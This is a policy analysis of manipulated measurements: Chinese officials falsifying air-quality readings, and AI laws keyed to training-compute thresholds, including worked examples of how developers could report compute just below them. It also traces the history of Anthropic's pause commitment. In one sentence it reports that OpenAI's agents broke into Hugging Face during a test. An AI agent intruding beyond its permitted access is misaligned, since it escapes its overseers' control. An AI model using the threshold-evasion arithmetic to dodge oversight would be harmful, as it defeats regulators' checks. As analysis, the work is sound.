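Satellite data are a rough measure of air pollution at ground level, and Greenstone and colleagues could use them only as monthly averages. They might therefore have missed a small rise in pollution. They are much less likely to have missed one large enough to explain a 35 percent jump, particularly one that happened on different dates in different cities.

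The increase also lasted through the following year, with cities that automated on 1 January 2013 reporting roughly 24 to 32 percent more PM10, relative to nearby cities that had not yet switched. Readings no longer showed detectable bunching at the thresholds of the air quality standards. Nitrogen dioxide readings rose by only 6 percent and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change, which fits the idea that officials had concentrated on manipulating PM10, the pollutant that counted.

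Greenstone and colleagues could test 74 cities individually and found statistically significant underreporting in 33 of them. Underreporting was worse in poorer cities and in those with dirtier air. Ghanem and Zhang had found the strongest evidence in richer cities, but they looked for a break in the reported readings at the threshold, which reveals only adjustments made close to it. Greenstone and colleagues measured the jump in reported pollution when monitoring was automated, which includes underreporting at any level.

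The false readings had affected the public as well as the evaluations. Online searches for anti-smog masks roughly tripled right after automation, though publicity about the new system may explain part of the increase.

### Cotton in the samplers at Xi'an

Automation stopped cities from editing the data, but people could still interfere with the air entering the instrument. In February 2016 the monitoring station in Xi'an's Chang'an district moved to a university roof. The environment ministry had hired an outside company to maintain it, and local officials were not allowed in. Li Sen, who headed the district's monitoring unit, used the move to get a key and memorise the password.

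Li and his subordinates then stuffed cotton into the samplers, which restricted airflow. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) reports that they did this 28 times in February and early March. Li testified that the head of the district's environment bureau, He Limin, had told them "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings".

The tampering was exposed because the station's readings diverged from those of its neighbours. According to a case summary from InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, PM10 at the station fell from 361 to 213 between 7 and 10 p.m. on 5 March, while the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. The next afternoon, the station's reading jumped from 188 to 426 in an hour, while readings nearby barely changed. Staff at the national monitoring centre noticed the low figures in an audit.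 Two of the subordinates deleted surveillance footage on Li's instructions, but investigators found cotton masks in Li's office, some cut into pieces.

In June 2017 a court convicted Li, He and three subordinates of disrupting computer systems and sentenced them to between 15 and 22 months in prison. In his defence, He had argued that merely acquiescing was not a crime. Two officials from Yanliang, another district of Xi'an, received 17 and 19 months for using cotton balls at a station there.

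The ministry had already used the false data in its rankings of 74 cities. By then, officials were competing on these rankings and on average pollution, so lower readings could help them even when no threshold was near. The frauds were also crude. One reading in Yanliang was less than a quarter of the readings at other stations in the district, and a smaller reduction might have gone unnoticed.

### Cleaning the air around the monitor

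Other officials changed the air around the instruments instead of tampering with the instruments themselves. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reported that when smog hit Shaoyang, in Hunan province, in late November 2017, the city government sent two trucks to spray water vapour near two monitoring stations. Inspectors found similar spraying in Jiangxi and Henan provinces. The penalties Caixin described were milder than those in Xi'an. Officials at one site received warnings and demerits, and the driver of the truck lost his job. The ministry admitted that it lacked effective punishments.

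Spraying is a form of real manipulation, but it cleans only the air around the monitor.

*Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) used satellite estimates of PM2.5 to look for the same behaviour across the country. Pollution near the monitors and further away had followed similar trends before automation, but afterwards it fell by 3.2 percent near the monitors relative to places further away. A summary of the work, *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), defines "near" as within 3 kilometres and reports no statistically significant effect on pollution in the city as a whole.

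In 121 government documents, 72 cities openly prescribed measures around the monitors, such as limits on coal, dust and traffic. Satellite data showed less industrial activity near the monitors and higher humidity, as one would expect from spraying. The gap was larger in cities that had manipulated their data before automation, which suggests that some officials replaced one method with another. This is less wasteful than false reporting because people who live near a monitor breathe cleaner air. The 3.2 percent gap is also far smaller than the underreporting that automation removed.

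False readings may not have stopped completely. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) compared hourly PM2.5 readings from official and US diplomatic monitors in five cities between January 2015 and June 2017, looking for hours when the two sets of readings departed from their usual relation. They concluded that four of the five local governments had underreported pollution, particularly on very polluted days.

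### Outside firms and their other contracts

In 2016 the ministry hired six private firms to run nearly 1,500 stations. It paid the firms directly and spread each firm's stations across several provinces to make close ties with local officials less likely. But cities also buy their own monitoring equipment and services, and they could buy these from the firm that ran their official stations.

In *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found that after the reform, the probability that a city signed a contract with its own monitoring firm in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points relative to the other five firms, from a base of 12.5 percent. The increase came mainly from cities whose Communist Party secretary was still young enough for promotion.

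After a city signed such a contract, pollution readings at its stations were 3.3 to 5 percent lower, while satellite estimates for the surrounding area did not change. Factories within 15 kilometres of a station also became less likely to receive a penalty for air pollution than factories 30 to 45 kilometres away.

Fisman and colleagues interpret this as an unspoken exchange of contracts for favourable readings. They have no direct evidence of a firm altering data, and cities chose when to sign. Their satellite measure also averages over a radius of 10 kilometres, so it could miss the effect of water sprayed beside a monitor. But the fall in penalties makes a real clean-up of nearby factories unlikely, and it would be a strange coincidence if cities tended to start spraying just after signing a contract. Some collusion seems the most likely explanation. The estimated distortion is again much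 smaller than the one Greenstone and colleagues found before automation.

### Beijing's red alerts

Beijing based its emergency alerts on a forecast, so better monitoring did not remove the city's discretion. Until early 2016, its rules called for a red alert, the highest of four levels, when the AQI was likely to exceed 200 for at least three days. A red alert closed schools, stopped outdoor construction and restricted car use.

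Fortune (2015) reported that PM2.5 in Beijing passed 600 micrograms per cubic metre around 1 December 2015, nearly 25 times the World Health Organization's guideline. The city kept its alert at orange, the second-highest level, and drew strong criticism for not raising it to red. Under the rules, even an extreme reading required a red alert only if the smog was also forecast to last long enough. On 7 December, with more smog forecast, Beijing announced its first red alert, and it issued another later that month.

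Two months later the city changed the rule so that, from the end of March 2016, a red alert would require a forecast daily average above 500 for one day, 300 for two days or 200 for four days. The official reason, according to Asia Today's *Beijing to raise “red alert” pollution threshold* (2016), was to give Beijing, Tianjin and four cities in Hebei province the same standard. Critics suspected that the city wanted fewer alerts, a view reflected in The Nanfang's headline *So Many Bad Smog Days, Beijing Needs to Raise the Threshold*.

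The change made the city less likely to shut down for long spells of moderately severe smog and more likely to do so for short, extreme ones. Three days at 250 would have caused a red alert only under the old rule, while two days at 350 or one day at 510 would cause one only under the new rule.

There was also a good case for a common standard. According to Dialogue Earth, city leaders hesitated to issue alerts because smog crosses city borders. A city could pay for a shutdown and still have dirty air if its neighbours did nothing. But the common standard did not have to be looser, since the other cities could have adopted Beijing's three-day rule. The change came so soon after two costly alerts that the critics had reasonable grounds for suspicion, though there is no direct evidence of the motive.

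Beijing revised its plan again that autumn. Caixin's *Beijing Sets New Rules to Automatically Trigger 'Red' Smog Warnings* (2016) describes a provision for red alerts when readings exceed 500, apparently in response to public criticism. Reports differ on the rule for longer episodes, which Hong Kong Free Press (2016) gave as 200 for three days, not four.

The environment ministry also gave cities less discretion over the forecast. It began sending them all the same notice when it expected smog, asking them to issue alerts based on the worst case in the forecast. During the smog of 10 to 12 December 2016, 42 cities issued alerts in line with these notices.

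## Legal duties triggered by the amount of computation used in training

An AI model's training compute is the number of additions and multiplications used to train it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Models with more training compute have generally been more capable, so lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York use it to pick out models that might be dangerous, and impose extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold. Developers measure the compute themselves, so, as in Chinese cities before automated monitoring, the party doing the measuring is worse off if the result is high.

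### What the thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

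California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Every developer of such a model must publish a report when releasing it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so a large company can't avoid these extra duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same two thresholds. It gives developers less time to report incidents and requires large ones to register with the state.

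| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million, for the fuller duties | $500 million, for the fuller duties |
| Time to report an incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |
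| Can a regulator designate a model below the threshold? | Yes | No | No |

### Who measures and who can check

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act, though they are not binding. A developer should estimate the total computation used in training before its main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain the method. The Commission can ask for more information and carry out its own evaluation of the model.

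A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category because it is not among the most advanced. The developer must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot use its safeguards as an argument, because the Commission treats a model with good safeguards as still posing the risk.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But a developer whose estimate comes to 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't have to notify anybody, so the Commission would first have to notice the model some other way, perhaps from its test scores.

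Under SB 53, each developer determines for itself whether the law applies and does not have to send its compute figures to the state. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the law, and the law protects safety staff who report violations. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

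### Estimating the total

For many language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

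A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore uses

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which is above the EU threshold. If the developer cuts the data to 8 trillion tokens, the total falls to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below it. The model would probably be slightly weaker, but not by anything like a fifth, because each extra trillion tokens usually adds less than the one before. This would be real manipulation.

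The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters to process every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so multiplying by the full number would overestimate the computation.

A developer can instead start from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose 5,000 chips with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second run for 70 days at 40 percent of that speed. The total is again about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer estimates the share at 32 percent, the total for the same training run falls to 9.6 × 10²⁴.

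The Commission accepts estimates that are, in the developer's best judgment, accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A report of 9.6 × 10²⁴ therefore allows for a true total of up to 1.25 × 10²⁵, a range that covers the original model trained on all 10 trillion tokens. Developers have to document their assumptions, so an inspector could question a strange one. But a developer could still choose whichever reasonable assumptions avoid the duties.

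### Ways to lower the count without losing much ability

The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities, but it lists exceptions, some of them major.

A developer that uses distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, does not have to count the compute used to train the imitated model toward the new model's EU total. Suppose a company has a model with 1 trillion parameters that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Using it to write 1 trillion tokens of text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on that text and another 4 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The smaller model's official total is the sum of these two steps, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is half the EU threshold. Yet it owes much of its ability to the larger model, whose training took ten times that total.

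A practical reason for this exception is that a company that learns from a rival's model usually can't know how much compute the rival used. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 took another approach. It explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

Under both the EU guidelines and SB 53, developers must count the compute from their own later rounds of training toward the total. Some of these rounds, particularly those that reward a model for solving problems, can improve its abilities a lot relative to the compute they use. In the EU, a different company that modifies the model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another company adds 2.9 × 10²⁴, the total is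 1.19 × 10²⁵, but neither company would normally have to notify the Commission.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that AI agents can solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computation. A model below the threshold could therefore perform like a larger one if a user paid for longer runs, and the extra computation would not count toward the threshold.

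A developer that generates 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100. But it doesn't have to count the computation used to generate publicly accessible data. A developer that used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate data and 8 × 10²⁴ to train on it would therefore be above the threshold unless it published the data. Developers probably won't find this an attractive way to avoid the duties, because publishing the data would help their rivals. They can also leave out safety tests, the separate models that score answers during training, and experiments that only taught their researchers something.

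### How efficiency gains change a fixed threshold

Better algorithms and data keep reducing the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of ability to compare models that had not taken the same tests. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year.

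At that rate, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would change in meaning as follows.

| Years after the law sets the threshold | Compute for a model that first needed 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute a model at the threshold would have needed at the start |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

California's governor signed SB 53 in late September 2025. On this estimate, if training a model to a given level of capability took 10²⁶ FLOP then, it would take only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by early December 2026.

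This drift is much larger than most of the manipulation described above. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model had to remove a fifth of its training data to get below the EU threshold. At the average rate of progress, it could instead wait about five weeks and train an equally capable model with less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The rate is uncertain. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a far higher estimate of how fast the compute needed to match an existing model falls. A commenter objected that newer models may score well partly because developers tuned them for the tests or because test questions had leaked into their training data, and the author agreed these were important limitations. Both problems could also affect lower estimates. But even a threefold gain each year would cut the compute needed for a given ability 27-fold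 in three years.

Whether the threshold becomes too high or too low depends on its purpose. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. If a certain level of ability makes that possible, then as training becomes more efficient, a growing number of dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold.

The EU defines its category relative to the most advanced models, covering those that match or exceed them. As the largest training runs grow, a fixed threshold also covers models that have fallen well behind the most advanced ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to deal with many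 models or keep raising the threshold.

### Pressure to move the EU threshold

The Commission can change the EU threshold without passing a new law. France and Germany pushed it to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French company Mistral had a clear stake in this because Epoch AI's estimates, as reported by the legal publisher LexisNexis, put its Large 2 model above the threshold, along with OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

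A higher threshold would help companies like Mistral, but that alone is not a reason to reject it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has often warned about AI's dangers, was among the experts who supported a revision. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April it had not committed to a change, and dozens of models were likely to cross the existing threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

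### Anthropic's models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Efficiency gains have let Anthropic train frontier models with less compute. In December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Many used far less, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that training compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of a model's capabilities. He was mainly replying to an OpenAI proposal to limit models by how well they predict text.

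These figures mean that a model can be among the best in the world without being a "frontier model" under California law. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold still has duties under SB 53, but it doesn't have to publish the report required for new frontier models when it releases a model below the threshold.

The same day, Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point for SB 53 but had been recommending 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and McCandlish said that relying on the higher figure alone had left this incident outside regulation. Outsiders can't check this claim because the leading developers generally keep their training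 compute secret.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of progress. That is roughly the time between the signing of SB 53 and the disclosure, so Anthropic's proposal would roughly restore the original coverage. Without further changes, the same gap would reopen by early 2028.

### Are developers aiming below the threshold?

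No public evidence shows that any developer has cut a training run or adjusted its figures to stay below a legal threshold. The low figures for Claude don't show this, because efficiency gains would have reduced Anthropic's training compute without any law. A company trying to avoid SB 53 would also have little reason to go far below 10²⁶ FLOP, since stopping just below would be enough.

Anthropic has also asked for a lower threshold. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The request has some commercial appeal, since Anthropic can use it to advertise that efficiency and a lower threshold would also bind rivals. But it would be an odd request from a company that had deliberately kept its models below the threshold.

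A company that already publishes safety reports and a safety framework gains little by avoiding SB 53, so B is low in the model of manipulation from the start of this report. The EU duties are more demanding, so a developer with a few employees and a model near 10²⁵ FLOP has a stronger reason to train slightly less.

Nobody outside the companies could easily detect this. Testing whether models cluster just below a threshold requires accurate compute figures from both sides of it, but the EU collects notifications only for models above it. Outside estimates are too rough to reveal a 20 percent cut. McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models. Even with good data, a cluster just below 10²⁵ might only mean that developers had chosen a round number as a safe limit.

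### The case for keeping a compute threshold

The main advantage of using training compute as a threshold is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, whereas a test of dangerous abilities requires an existing model. Compute also lets small developers find out cheaply that the law does not apply to them. For example, someone fine-tuning a model on a few dozen chips can tell without commissioning a study of whether the model could help make biological weapons.

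Large amounts of compute are hard to hide. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP occupies tens of thousands of advanced chips for weeks, and chip suppliers, cloud companies and electricity providers have records. A developer might reduce its reported total by 20 percent with a few convenient assumptions, but it would struggle to justify a 90 percent reduction. An error of 20 percent does little harm when the threshold is only a rough filter, because models just above and just below it are about equally dangerous.

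*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an early defence of compute thresholds, recommended using them only as an initial filter. Regulators would look more closely at models above the threshold and use tests to decide which safeguards those models needed. The paper also called for regular updates and additional indicators, so much of the evidence on drift does not undermine its argument. The laws have followed its advice on filtering more closely than its advice on updates and additional indicators.

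Critics also object to the cost. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned in November 2026 that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden smaller developers and help richer ones. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, 100 times the proposed threshold. Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakened that comparison, because some frontier models had used less than a tenth of that amount. A revenue threshold like California's would also exempt most small developers from the heavier duties.

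A revenue threshold does not help regulate capable models trained with less compute than the legal threshold. The EU can designate such a model if it learns of the model in time. California and New York have no equivalent power, so a dangerous model below 10²⁶ FLOP stays outside their rules for frontier models until legislators lower the threshold.

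## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so AI developers have tied many of their promises to the model's abilities instead. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR in 2023, called these if-then commitments in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. They include a promise to delay training or release if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones.

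Anthropic's policy is the best documented because the company keeps old versions online with a list of changes. Outsiders can therefore trace the history of its promise to pause, which the company withdrew in February 2026.

### The 2023 promise

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined but promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

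Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this commitment in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

This trigger compares a model's ability with the state of the company's safeguards. Anthropic could avoid a pause by finishing the safeguards in time, which is what the policy was meant to encourage. It could also avoid one by underrating the model or lowering the standard for the safeguards.

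The 2023 policy left a margin for error in the tests. It measured growth in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more training compute. Anthropic was to test again after each fourfold increase, or after three months of other improvements, and the tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model just short of triggering the warning at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below that level.

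### The 2024 rewrite

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several shortfalls on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests did not use basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because Anthropic had no method that could predict it with confidence. The company judged that none of these shortfalls had posed more than minimal risk.

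Weak prompting makes a model look less capable than it is, so the error worked in Anthropic's favor. But the company reported the problem itself, and nothing suggests that it weakened the tests on purpose.

In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic dealt with some of these shortfalls by changing the rule. It lengthened the three-month interval to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with an informal forecast. It also gave up tests fixed in advance, explaining in the changelog that they "may miss emerging risks or be overly conservative". Instead, its staff had to write a report arguing that a model was far enough below each threshold, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the argument was good enough.

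There was a good reason for this change, since a developer can train a model to do well or badly on a known test, and old tests go out of date. But the indicator was now a judgement by two company officers, which outsiders could not easily compare with a threshold. The main protection was that Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

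### A narrower standard, then a new model

Version 2.1 of the policy, from March 2025, dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. Two months later, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for this, noting that the main version history did not mention the change, although it linked to a marked-up copy of the policy that did. Anthropic replied that it had defined the abilities that would require ASL-4. It had not published the detailed warning tests that the 2023 policy promised.

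On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The standard already did not require protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, the employees best placed to steal a model. The policy defines sophisticated insiders as people who have access to the systems that process model weights, or can request it.

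Anthropic's reason was that ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger of many ordinary users getting help with weapons. Those users were more likely to get help through a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards, than through theft, and few employees could steal a model anyway. This reasoning is plausible but incomplete, because one thief who posted the weights online would give everyone a copy without safeguards.

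The change mattered for the pause because Anthropic's promise to stop training depended only on security. If a model in training matched the capabilities of one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until it met the security standard, whether or not its protections against misuse were ready. Even then, a pause was one of several options. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network.

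Days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time. Kaplan told Time that, in internal tests, the model had done better than its predecessors at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, but it had not established that it had, and it called the safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action".

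The commitment did much of what its designers had hoped. Anthropic took the measurement itself and had a commercial interest in a low result, but it still accepted the costlier safeguards when the evidence was unclear. These included classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. The narrowing of the security standard makes the episode harder to judge, because it is unclear whether Anthropic could have met the earlier wording. A company that relaxes a requirement days before it takes effect also invites the same suspicion that Beijing did when it changed its rule for red alerts.

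### The "zone of ambiguity"

If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards, and it expected the clear evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act too. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that this mostly failed because models approached thresholds without definitely passing them, a situation it calls the "zone of ambiguity".

Its example is biology, where Anthropic's models came to pass most of the tests that were quick and easy to run. The company could then no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic therefore supported a long trial in which people did real laboratory work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

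Suppose a trial lasts nine months and the company releases a new model every three. By the time the trial ends, the model it tested is three releases old. If that model gave dangerous help, the newer ones probably can too, but a finding that it gave little help is much weaker evidence about them. A slow trial can therefore rarely rule out a danger in time, although it can confirm one.

The policy required Anthropic to add the safeguards even when it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold. This was feasible at ASL-3. The higher levels would probably have required protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's announcement cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, that describes the strongest standard of this kind as "currently not possible". A company that had to add such safeguards in every unclear case could have faced a pause with no foreseeable end,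 based on evidence that would not convince its rivals to pause too.

This gave Anthropic a strong incentive to conclude that its models were below the higher thresholds. Williams and Freund list this incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the new policy, since a company that loses heavily by declaring a threshold crossed may give a misleading picture of the risk. In the model of manipulation from the start of this report, B had become very large. The reading was also easy to shift, because it was a written argument that the company's own officers approved.

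### What replaced the pause

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer promises to keep the risk from the company's own models acceptable whatever others do. It now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still commits to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological weapons. Security against theft by governments is now a recommendation that it "cannot commit to following" by itself.

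The new policy relies more on public reporting. Anthropic must publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". It grades its own progress on them. Every three to six months it must also publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to hold it accountable, must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

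Outside reviewers must examine a Risk Report only if it covers a very capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review in other cases.

An appendix still contains a promise to delay, but the promise depends on competitors. It applies only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could do the work of large, top research teams or greatly speed it up.

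| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
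| At least one such rival cannot make a strong safety argument | No promise to delay |
| Too little information to tell | To use its best judgement |

If a rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

The 2026 appendix therefore moved the burden of proof. The 2025 policy required Anthropic to be more cautious when it was uncertain about a model, but under the appendix it has to delay only if it has good evidence about other companies, and it can go ahead if it is uncertain about them.

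### An indicator that rivals control

If a commitment to pause depends on competitors, their behaviour becomes part of the indicator. Anthropic can test its own models, but it has to use what other companies publish and release to infer what they have built and how well they protect it. A rival can unintentionally free Anthropic from its promise by developing a strong model carelessly, or just by keeping its safety work secret.

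A single rival without good safeguards is enough to keep the promise from applying. Suppose five rivals are close to building such a model, and each has an 80 percent chance of having good safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all five have them is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The promise becomes less likely to apply as more companies reach the frontier.

Rivals have little reason to trigger the condition deliberately, since most would be glad to see Anthropic delay. A rival that wanted a delay would try to look slow or safe. Anthropic itself has a reason to see rivals as close behind and careless, and it also judges the evidence. The Swiss authorities were in a similar position when they both granted Credit Suisse state support and treated that support as the trigger for writing off the bonds, although Anthropic does not control the facts it is judging.

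If several developers adopt such conditions, each can cite the others as a reason to continue. All of them might be willing to wait if the rest did, but they could still continue because nobody had shown that the rest would wait. The condition can also encourage stronger safeguards, because a company that publishes convincing evidence of its own makes it harder for Anthropic to justify weaker ones.

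Anthropic's policy included conditions about rivals before 2026. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 rewrite broadened this exception. Under it, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

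OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. Under its policy, a model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company may adjust these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to:

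- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI's clause is harder to invoke than Anthropic's 2024 footnote because it requires a rival to have released something, which outsiders can see. Anthropic's footnote can be invoked on a forecast that a rival is about to pass a threshold. OpenAI's clause also leaves the company's ordinary requirements in place until it announces a change.

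But OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions, and the last one may be easy to meet. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI required 80, and a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 30. If "more protective" means better than the rival, OpenAI could lower its own requirement to 31. The condition about overall risk would then have to prevent such a large cut, and it may not, because a company can often argue that a second dangerous model adds little risk when one is already available. The next company can make the same argument.

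### A broken promise or an honest correction

Critics objected most to how Anthropic and its staff had described the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company "to a mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. Mowshowitz also quotes an early exchange in which Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, rebuked someone for doubting that the policy made clear when the company would pause. Hubinger later said his comment was about what the conditions for pausing were, not whether Anthropic might change them.

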